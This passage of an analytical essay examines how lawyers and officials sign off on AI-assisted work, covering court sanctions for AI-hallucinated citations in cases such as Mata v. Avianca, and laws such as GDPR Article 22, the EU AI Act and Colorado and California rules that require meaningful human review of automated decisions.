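| If she decides first, her answer counts | Check that a disagreement stops the case | Agudo and colleagues' participants gave up correct judgements |
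| Overriding costs her no more than agreeing | Compare the time, approvals and performance ratings involved | Day's account, and the extra approval for RisCanvi changes |

The evidence for the last condition is the weakest because it consists of one doctor's account and a pattern with several possible explanations. The first condition can be checked by counting cases and measuring time, without an experiment.

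Some laws also require reviewers to have competence and authority. If an office cannot meet these conditions, it should reduce the caseload, fix reviewers' access or stop asking for the signature. If a decision is marked "not reviewed", the family and the appeal judge at least know that nobody has checked it yet.

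## Signed court filings that contain AI errors

Lawyers keep signing court filings that cite cases an AI system invented, even though a signature should be more likely to make someone check a machine's work here than in most settings. A lawyer can usually look up every case she cites, understand it, and remove the citation if the case does not exist. Her name is on the filing, her duty to check it is much older than AI, and a judge who finds a mistake can fine her in a public order.

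### What the signature certifies

In US federal trial courts, *Rule 11* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign every pleading and written motion. By presenting the paper to the court, the lawyer certifies four things, which a federal magistrate judge quotes in Barksdale's *Rules Suggestion 26-CV-21* (2026):

- The paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay.
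- Existing law supports its legal arguments, or there is a serious argument for changing the law.
- Its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation.
- Its denials of the other side's claims are warranted by the evidence, or reasonably based on a lack of information.

A lawyer who signs a filing certifies it only to the best of her knowledge, but she must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". In *Business Guides* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this objective standard even to a client who had signed a filing. A lawyer who cites a fake case without looking it up therefore breaks the rule, even if she sincerely believes the case is real.

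A Rule 11 signature is a stronger statement than "I have reviewed this recommendation" because it certifies that an inquiry took place. But it doesn't name any particular check, and lawyers often sign without considering what their signature means, according to Richmond (2025) in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*.

In England, the duty comes mainly from the professional codes of barristers and solicitors, which forbid them to mislead the court. A judge can report a lawyer to the regulator, make her pay costs or, in serious cases, start contempt proceedings.

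### Mata and Ayinde

In the first well-known case, a passenger sued Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for legal research, and it invented at least six court decisions. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the court papers without meaningfully verifying them, according to Midpage's case summary, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the lawyers Schwartz and LoDuca stood by the decisions they had cited when Avianca's lawyers and the judge could not find them. Damien Charlotin's online database *AI Hallucination Cases* records that they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge Kevin Castel found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith by consciously avoiding the truth and making misleading statements after others raised the problem. He fined them and their firm $5,000 jointly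 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

In the best-known English case, *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), Frederick Ayinde's lawyers cited five cases that did not exist. Mr Justice Ritchie dealt with the matter in the High Court. Many people suspected AI, but Regan (2025), in *The insider*, notes that there is no accepted explanation of where the cases came from.

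A second hearing took place to consider whether to start contempt proceedings, according to Kingsley Napley's *Judgment handed down in “fake cases” judicial review* (2025). In the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), two senior judges decided not to start them but referred the lawyers to their regulators. The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources. In *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor had relied on research his client had done using AI.

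### The count and the penalties

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. His list had 149 entries in June 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), and 719 when Social Science Space published *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026). Vaquill, a legal data company, reported 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October. The list grew by about five entries a day between those two dates, though some may be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

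Vaquill counted 1,492 entries from the United States, of which 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 concerned lawyers. Entries concerning lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 up to October.

Only 116 of the 587 entries record a professional sanction, and some record only a warning. Among the 158 that involve a sum of money, the median is $3,000. If checking a brief takes two hours that a lawyer could bill at $300 an hour, a $3,000 fine makes checking worthwhile only when the chance of a fine is above 20%. But the fine is seldom the lawyer's only loss, since a public order can also drive away clients.

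Some penalties are much heavier. The largest sum on the list for an American lawyer is $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. After a judge ended a New York lawyer's case as a punishment, the lawyer had to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who uncovered his use of AI, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that Ohio's highest court suspended a lawyer indefinitely in November 2026 for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other violations.

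Judges often punish lawyers more for hiding an AI error than for making it. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court said the penalty might have been lighter if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first tried to correct the filing. This gives lawyers a strong reason to admit the error once someone finds a fake case, but less reason to check for fake cases before filing.

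### Why the count cannot show that signatures fail

Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, argues from the growing number of cases that Rule 11 has failed to deter lawyers from citing fake law. Similarly, National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could* cites more than 1,500 caught errors as evidence that disclosure rules "are not working". The count cannot support either conclusion, because it depends on three unknown quantities:

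count = *N* × *e* × *d*.

Here *N* is the number of filings prepared with AI, *e* is the share of them that contain invented material, and *d* is the share of those that end up in the database. Entries for American lawyers rose about fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025. If *N* grew tenfold and *d* tripled, *e* must have halved, meaning lawyers or their tools had become twice as reliable.

Nobody knows *N*, the number of filings prepared with generative AI. Rodriguez cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of lawyers at private American firms used generative AI for at least one purpose at work, but this doesn't show how many filings they prepared with it. Detection has probably improved, since judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for and Charlotin has built software that checks citations automatically. But the errors have also become harder to spot, because invented quotations from real cases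 are now common and a reader who only checks that the case exists will miss them.

The database doesn't include lawyers who find fake cases in their drafts and delete them. Rule 11 also requires a signature on every filing, so there are no unsigned filings to compare with the signed ones.

Because of the same gaps, nobody can conclude that the problem is small. Social Science Space calls the 719 cases then known a tiny fraction of American litigation, but adds that courts may have missed others. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* proposes that federal courts report their AI-related sanctions, which would make the count more complete but still leave out errors nobody caught. The database does show that hundreds of lawyers have signed filings containing errors they could have found by looking up their own citations.

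### A separate certificate about AI

After Mata, many American judges decided that a lawyer's ordinary signature was not enough. Brescia (2024) sorts their orders into several types, from simple reminders to rules that require lawyers to disclose any use of AI and certify that the filing is accurate. Judge Kai Scott in Pennsylvania requires both, according to *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*. In New York, Judge Broderick provides a sample certificate and may penalise lawyers who omit it. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks such orders, reads his order as requiring no certificate when lawyers use AI for research. The fake cases in the Mata filing came from that kind of use.

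The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered requiring a certificate with every filing. Lawyers would have declared either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had reviewed all AI-generated text for accuracy and approved it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *5th Circuit Seeks Comment on Proposed AI Rule*. Many of the thirteen comments the court received objected that lawyers already had this duty. In 2024 the court dropped the proposal and warned in a notice, *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, that "I used AI" would not excuse misconduct.

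Two years later, in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), the Fifth Circuit considered a brief containing 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. The brief was part of an appeal against a lower court's sanctions on another lawyer at the same firm for failing to investigate a client's claims. The judges fined the only lawyer who had signed the brief $2,500. They wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better", but gave no sign of regretting their decision on the certificate.

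A certificate probably would not have stopped this lawyer. She did not mention AI when the court first asked her to explain the errors, and when it asked directly, she admitted only to using AI to organise her arguments. Someone willing to mislead judges who are already suspicious would probably sign a false certificate too.

Courts have taken different approaches in 2026:

- Florida added a line to its existing signature rule. From 15 June, everyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) also barred lower state courts from demanding their own AI disclosures or certificates, which had become a patchwork.
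- New York's state courts allow AI and do not require disclosure, but lawyers who use it must review the paper carefully, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *New Rule Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- The Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, adopted a rule in November that requires human review of all filings prepared with AI. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, calls the move unprecedented.
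- Barksdale has proposed adding Florida's line to Rule 11 itself. The responsible committee was due to consider the idea in October, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Urges Nationwide Rule to Curb Fake AI-generated Case Citations*.

### Whether certificates help

A specific certificate can alert a lawyer to a risk she has overlooked. The lawyers in *Mata* had not realised that ChatGPT could invent cases, and a certificate that mentioned AI-generated citations might have prompted them to check. A lawyer who has signed one also can't plead ignorance. Both benefits have shrunk as the problem has become well known. By 2026, the judges in *Fletcher* no longer accepted ignorance of the risk as an excuse, whether or not a lawyer had signed a certificate.

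The main objection to certificates is that they repeat an existing duty. Black (2026), in *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*, calls it absurd to make lawyers promise that their cases exist, and sees fake citations as incompetence that courts can already punish. According to the Texas Lawbook, the Fifth Circuit's certificate could also have led to side disputes about compliance and interfered with legitimate uses of AI. For example, a lawyer might avoid a tool that would have found a real precedent because she does not want to explain her use of it to a judge.

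Florida's wording avoids some of these problems because it applies to the citations, whatever tool produced them. A lawyer doesn't have to decide whether her research database counts as AI, and the rule covers a case like Ayinde, where nobody has established the source of the fake citations. The wording also gives her something specific to check, though like any specific statement it may lead her to check nothing else. A judge's letter reproduced in Spill's *Lawyers' Bar Journal Article Discussing Their AI Hallucination Errors* quotes one lawyer as saying, "I checked the cases but not the quotes." The judge replied that an inquiry without checking the quotes is never reasonable.

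No published study appears to have compared filings in courts with and without certificates. Such a study would be feasible because federal courts usually assign cases to judges at random, and judges in the same courthouse often have different rules. Researchers could run a citation checker on every filing instead of waiting for someone to complain. If one filing in 200 contained an invented citation and certificates halved that rate, they would need about 9,400 filings from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They might still underestimate the benefit if lawyers who learned to check citations for one judge did so for every judge.

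### Signing for someone else's work

Lawyers signed other people's work long before AI. In Mata v. Avianca, Judge Castel wrote that good lawyers properly get help from juniors, students and databases, and can also get it from AI, but that they keep a "gatekeeping role". The signer answers for the contents no matter who prepared them. A Colorado lawyer who falsely blamed an intern for material ChatGPT had fabricated was suspended for a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it.

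Lawyers are still responsible for checking their filings when they use a specialist's tool. In *Farris*, a 2026 appeal, a lawyer had used CoCounsel, an AI product from the publisher of Westlaw, and the court warned that the risk of errors remains even with trusted suppliers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found that leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Newer versions may do better, but a signer can't tell from a tool's brand whether a particular citation is real.

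Courts sometimes consider the signer's position when they set the penalty. In a Delaware case described in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, a local lawyer, had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

The signer needs a check that does not depend on whoever prepared the work. The lawyers in Mata instead accepted ChatGPT's own copies of its cases as proof that the cases existed. A junior colleague can explain where she found a case, and may admit that she did not read it, but an AI system can produce a convincing explanation for a case it has made up. The caseworker can't rely on her system's one-sentence explanation either, because it comes from the same source as the recommendation.

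Organisations can make such a check easier by requiring the preparer to show how to find the evidence. Illinois plans to make lawyers link each case they cite to its text, according to eDiscovery Today (2026). According to another article in the National Law Review, links are preferable to certificates, which "change paperwork, not practice". Like the reproducer requested from AI assistants in the Linux kernel's guide, a link lets the next person test the claim. Somebody still has to read the case to confirm that it supports the argument.

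## Meeting legal requirements for human review

A judge can fine a lawyer for the contents of a court filing she signs. Laws on automated decisions mostly place duties on the organisation rather than the individual reviewer, but what the reviewer does can determine whether the law treats a decision as human or automated. If it counts as human, the person affected may lose rights they would have had if software had made it. Courts and regulators have therefore had to say how much a person must do before a decision counts as human.

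### Article 22 and the "token gesture"

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

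A decision can still count as "solely" automated if a person just clicks "approve", according to joint guidelines issued by the EU's data protection regulators in 2018. The regulators said that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 of the GDPR therefore still applies when a bank employee signs a refusal because the score was low.

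### Uber's drivers

Several drivers tested the rule in the Dutch courts after Uber closed their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that its software had only flagged the drivers and that a specialist team had made the decisions. A district court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that part of the ruling in 2023 because Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic.

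Uber had people in the process, but the appeal court found that the company had not shown they made a difference. An office whose only evidence is the caseworker's name and the time she clicked would have the same problem.

According to *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026), the Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000 over similar decisions. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers it suspected of fraud and permanently removed some with low ratings. The authority found that these decisions were fully automated and that Uber had not told drivers this. The case began with a complaint involving 171 French drivers and led to the second-largest GDPR fine so far. Uber is appealing the fine, which it calls disproportionate. It says that people are now involved in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them.

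Hennis points out that Article 22 binds the organisation that makes the decision, no matter who built the software. A benefits office can buy a well-documented system and still break the rule, since the supplier's documents cannot show whether anyone in the office read a family's file.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The Act applies even when a person makes the final decision.

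Article 14 is mainly about design. The system's supplier must build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Act also explicitly requires that they be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. For biometric identification, the article also requires two people to confirm a match.

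Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The reference to automation bias is welcome, but training people about it did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's flight simulator. Article 26 sets no minimum time per case, so an office could train the caseworker, give her an override button and send her 120 files a day. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that counts as "necessary support".

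These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. McClune (2026) writes in *AI's human in the loop means you* that most global companies will have to comply by December 2027, and complains that nobody has explained exactly how.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and then replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions, in force since February 2026, define a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement" and require organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision.

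The Act also made automated decisions easier to justify. Unless a decision uses sensitive data, such as health records, an organisation no longer needs one of the three grounds in the EU's version. It must instead tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An office without enough reviewers can therefore be honest that its decisions are automated, instead of collecting signatures, and have its staff work on the cases that people dispute.

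The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, described real human involvement in AI guidance that predates the Act. Reviewers should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available data and other relevant factors, and have the authority to reject it. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated.

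A high rate of agreement is ambiguous evidence, though. If a system is right in 98% of cases, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 98% of the time, but a reviewer who accepts every output without opening a file agrees about as often. The regulator's second condition distinguishes between them.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has the most detailed rules on this point. Its *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 about jobs, housing, education, loans, insurance, health care and public benefits. It covers software whose output "materially influences" the decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

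If such a decision goes against someone, the organisation must explain the decision and the software's role within 30 days. On request, it must also tell the person how to correct their data and offer them "meaningful human review", though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained to review the decision and have the authority to change it. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence, know the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output, and "not default to the system output".

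That definition is close to the conditions an office should meet before asking anyone to sign. But it applies only to a later review, after the harm has occurred and if the affected person asks for one. The statute does not require anyone to review the initial decision before it takes effect.

The first reviewer matters because of a rule about evidence, which the state's attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the text. If a system produces a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person, and the organisation looks at it before or while deciding, the rules presume that it materially influenced the decision. An organisation that wants to rebut this can offer evidence that the decision-maker:

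- independently reviewed "substantial information" other than the system's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority and subject expertise to reach her own view
- made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

One example in the rules is a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but evidence of the manager's work on the samples and interviews can probably rebut it. A manager who just hires the highest-scoring candidate has no such evidence.

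The US Chamber of Commerce objected to an October draft of the rule, in which the presumption applied when the decision-maker had seen the output and the decision matched it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the Chamber that this confuses correlation with causation, because the presumption also covers careful reviewers who reach the same answer independently. In the Chamber's view, that removes part of the incentive to review at all. The adopted wording appears to drop the matching condition, so the presumption is broader but no longer singles out decision-makers who agree with the output.

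The experiments support some presumption, since some of Agudo and colleagues' participants gave up correct judgements after seeing a wrong AI assessment. Other people cannot observe whether a recommendation changed the caseworker's mind, and she may not know herself. A mistaken presumption also has mild consequences, because the organisation has to explain the decision and offer a review, but the presumption does not establish that the organisation discriminated or decided wrongly.

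Crenshaw also writes that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override. This omits the statute's requirements on primary evidence, knowledge of the system and not defaulting to the system's output, which are the ones a rubber-stamp review would fail.

The rules set a lower standard for what people must be told about the first review. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), requires the explanation to describe the role of any human reviewer. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord tells a tenant that an employee reviews the score and the data behind it. Like "I have reviewed this recommendation", that statement could be true whether the employee spends an hour on the review or only glances at the material.

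According to Staney, an organisation must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist". The ban keeps the second reviewer from starting with the system's answer, but it may be hard to enforce. McClune cites a report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.

### Gaps in Colorado's law

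The Act exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer. If the caseworker's office switched off the recommendation and kept the summary, the tool might be exempt. The caseworker might then make fewer commission errors, since she would have no recommendation to follow, but a summary that left out the letter about the new baby would mislead her just as much.

The Act also excludes fraud prevention and most decisions by organisations subject to the federal health privacy law, including health insurers. It might therefore not cover a system like Michigan's for detecting unemployment fraud, or bulk denials of medical claims like those Cigna's doctors reportedly signed. The Act lists public benefits among the decisions it covers, but its duties apply to "a person doing business in Colorado", and it is unclear whether that includes a state agency.

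Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be corrected, he must generally give the organisation 60 days to correct it, unless the organisation acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time post. According to Staney, a court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI has suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Staney also notes that the adopted rules are not yet final.

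### California's two sets of rules

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they treat human involvement in almost the opposite way. They apply only when a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

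The rules do not apply to a business that meets this test. Littler, an employment law firm, presents this as an option for employers but warns that it may be impractical when software ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs. A manager who reads one score alongside a personnel file could plausibly meet the test. In Colorado, the same manager would face a presumption and have to produce evidence to rebut it.

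California's other law, SB 947, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a human reviewer must corroborate the output with supporting information, such as managers' evaluations, the person's work or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. If the employer acts on a corroborated output, the worker receives a written notice that a system was the main basis for the decision and that a person corroborated the output.

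Corroboration is a better standard than approval because a reviewer cannot meet it by simply agreeing, but the supporting information must come from outside the data the system used. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told US labour regulators that its system generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity "without input from supervisors", though Amazon said supervisors could override it. One Baltimore warehouse, with some 2,500 employees, dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in roughly a year. A reviewer who checked one of those dismissals against the warehouse's productivity records would be comparing the system's output with the data it had used. She would need other evidence, such as the worker's account of why a scanner had sat idle.

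The penalty is at most $500 per violation, and workers cannot sue under the law. If corroborating a dismissal takes a manager two hours at $60 an hour, skipping it is cheaper unless the chance of a penalty exceeds 24%. A large employer might still comply to avoid publicity or because its lawyers insist.

### Human acts and proof of review

| Law and date | Trigger | What the human must do | Evidence | Who is liable |
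|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (since May 2018) | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | Consider all the relevant data, with the authority and competence to change the decision | The organisation must be able to demonstrate compliance | The organisation that decides |
| UK version (since February 2026) | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Weigh the recommendation and be able to reject it | Signs that reviewers genuinely assessed the output | The organisation that decides |
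| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (December 2027) | Use of a high-risk system | Oversee the system and be able to override it | System logs, for at least six months | The supplier for design, the user for oversight |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (1 January 2027, enforcement suspended) | Output that materially influences a decision, presumed if the decision-maker saw it | On request, review primary evidence without defaulting to the output | For rebuttal: independent review, time, authority and expertise | The organisation using the system, and the developer for its own duties |
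| California privacy regulations (1 January 2027) | A business's significant decision without human involvement | Interpret the output, analyse it with other information and be able to change the decision | Whatever shows that the reviewer did all three | The business |
| California SB 947 (1 July 2027) | Primary reliance on a system to discipline or dismiss | Corroborate the output | Supporting information, and a notice to the worker | The employer |

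The AI Act requires organisations to appoint a trained overseer, and SB 947 requires corroboration by a reviewer. Colorado's rule on rebuttal and the Dutch appeal court's decision put pressure on organisations to prove that a review was genuine.

A manager can satisfy a duty to appoint someone by filling in an organisation chart. If her office has to show that the caseworker had enough time, 120 files a day becomes evidence against it, and she has a reason to pay for more review time. Providing this proof can also become a formality, as the nurses' double-checks did, so a regulator should compare some records with the original documents as well as checking that the records exist.

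None of the six makes the employee who signs liable for failing to review properly, although her employer may still discipline her. No study has tested whether any of them makes reviewers more careful.

### Doubts among financial regulators

Some regulators think that human review receives too much attention. In May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, suggested that firms retaining overall accountability matters more than human review, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026).

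The evidence on workloads and failing systems supports this view, because managers are better placed than reviewers to deal with both. A bank may also make more automated decisions in an hour than its staff could read in a year.

But overall results can hide individual mistakes. A 2% error rate may satisfy the senior manager even though a family in that 2% has lost its food assistance because nobody read a letter. Somebody has to be able to read that letter and change the decision. Michigan's figures also suggest that even a poor review can remove many false accusations. An office could keep human review for decisions that seriously harm people or that people dispute, and hold a named manager accountable for the error rate across all decisions.

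### A review record for the caseworker

The hardest review to prove is one in which the caseworker agrees with the system, since an override is already some evidence that she thought for herself. Suppose that the system recommends rejecting a family because its income is above the limit, and she reaches the same conclusion. With invented figures, her record could look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
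|---|---|
| Reviewer | Her name, job title and last training date. She can approve, change or reject without a manager's consent |
| Evidence she read first | Pay slips dated 3, 17 and 31 May, total $2,610. Letter reporting a baby born on 2 May |
| Her own finding, 10:07 | Household of three, limit $2,500. Income is $110 too high. Reject |
| System's output, shown at 10:08 | "Reject: income above limit." Household of two, limit $2,000. Version 4.2 |
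| Differences | The system missed the baby. The outcome is the same |
| Decision and reason | Reject, because income exceeds the limit for three people |
| Time | File opened at 10:01, decision signed at 10:10 |
| Follow-up | Missing baby reported to the team that monitors the system. Letter sent to the family |

The record covers most of the legal requirements for the reviewer. It documents her authority and training, the primary evidence she considered and the time she had. In Colorado the presumption would still apply, because she saw the recommendation before she signed, but her finding at 10:07 is good evidence that she had already reached her own view. She also found an error that someone who had only read the recommendation could not have found, although it did not change the outcome this time.

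The office should send the family a full explanation even if it expects to rebut the presumption, since it might fail. The letter should give the correct reason, describe the system's part in the decision, and say how to correct the data and ask for a review. Someone else should do that review, without the system's help. Colorado requires organisations to keep the records they need to show compliance for at least three years after a decision.

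The software can fill in the times, the version number and the caseworker's details, so she types only what she found. Even so, this case took nine minutes. At that pace she could finish 53 files in an eight-hour day, compared with 80 at six minutes each.

The office could save time by using the full form only for recommended rejections and a random selection of recommended approvals. Without those approvals, the reviewer would soon realise that the full form means "reject", and would know the system's recommendation before she opened the first pay slip.

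## When the signer is blamed for errors they could not prevent

A detailed record can protect a caseworker who checked a file properly, but a signature alone can leave her open to blame, because it shows that she approved the decision but not whether she could have caught the mistake. If a family wrongly loses its benefits, the office can point to her signature, discipline her and keep using the system. Critics argue that sign-off requirements often have this result, and that they protect institutions better than they protect the people affected.

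### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people who supervise automated systems can absorb blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike the crumple zone in a car, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the person nearest to it.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that the reactor had too much water and shut off the backup pumps, which made the accident much worse.

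Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on "human error". A presidential commission later described wider problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but objects that many accounts went no further. Other people had designed the control room, and managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage set off the accident.

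Rules can produce the same result even when journalists play no part. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly under its certification if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can have failed. Office forms can have a similar effect when they call the system's output a "recommendation" and the result "the caseworker's decision". Every wrong result is then the caseworker's error by definition, even if it began in the software.

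Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, which the *New York Times* blamed on a "computer mistake" in a headline. Elish points out that the public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first one, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. An office that looks for someone to blame in the week of a scandal, before anyone has examined the software, is more likely to blame the signer.

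### Oversight rules as cover for bad systems

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, extends the objection from accidents to the oversight rules themselves. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight, and argues that most research shows people cannot perform the oversight these documents call for. The promise of a human check then makes a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to adopt, and when it fails, front-line staff are blamed instead of the leaders who chose it and the suppliers who built it.

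Green thinks this lets agencies promote an algorithm's strengths while answering criticism by pointing to human review. Austria's employment service described its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics raised its limitations, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review.

Police in Detroit arrested an innocent man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green concludes that the chief and the suppliers were more responsible for the arrest than the people who acted on the match.

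This case is less one-sided than Three Mile Island, because the detective could have looked for other evidence. An error rate of 24 in 25 is a reason not to buy the system, and also a reason not to arrest anyone on a match alone. The detective and the chief can both be to blame, and the department was wrong to treat disciplining the detective as an answer to questions about the chief.

Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is also too sweeping. He himself cites a study in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But his argument about blame doesn't depend on it, because even a reliable reviewer can draw attention away from the person who decided to use the system.

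He proposes instead that the agency justify the system before using it. The agency would have to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned human review works, and then get approval from the public or its representatives.

### Why keep a named person

Removing the signature would not make anyone else answer for the decision. If nobody signs, the office can tell a family that the software made the mistake, and the supplier can reply that the office chose the settings. Elish agrees that holding people accountable is reasonable, since society cannot hold a machine to account in the same way.

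Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, call this kind of gap a "responsibility vacuum". They note that employees usually keep final responsibility for their decisions after an organisation introduces such software, although they had no say in introducing it. They propose mapping who is responsible for choosing, using and evaluating the system, and they built a prototype tool to help employers and works councils do so.

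In the caseworker's office, the director who bought the system could sign for the evidence that it is accurate enough. The caseworker's manager could sign for her workload and her access to the pay slips, and the caseworker would sign only for what she did with the file. The office could also be liable to the family for every wrong decision, whoever caused it. The caseworker's signature would then identify someone who can explain the case, without making her solely responsible for any error.

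Professionals disagree about how to divide the liability. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving an AI system, and another 41% preferred that the radiologist and the manufacturer share it.

### Measuring the human contribution

Dividing responsibility would be easier if someone could measure how much the signer influences decisions. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose such a measure. They distinguish the duties that an organisation gives a person from causal responsibility, which is her actual contribution to outcomes. They measure the second as the share of the variation in outcomes that the automation does not determine. When a system makes a recommendation and a person makes the final choice, the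 formula is

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

Here *Y* is the recommendation, *Z* is the final decision, and *H* is entropy, which information theory uses to quantify uncertainty. *H*(*Z*) is the negative sum, over all possible decisions, of each decision's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability. *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the average uncertainty about the decision that remains once the recommendation is known. The measure is 0 if the recommendation always determines the decision, and 1 if knowing the recommendation does not help to predict the decision.

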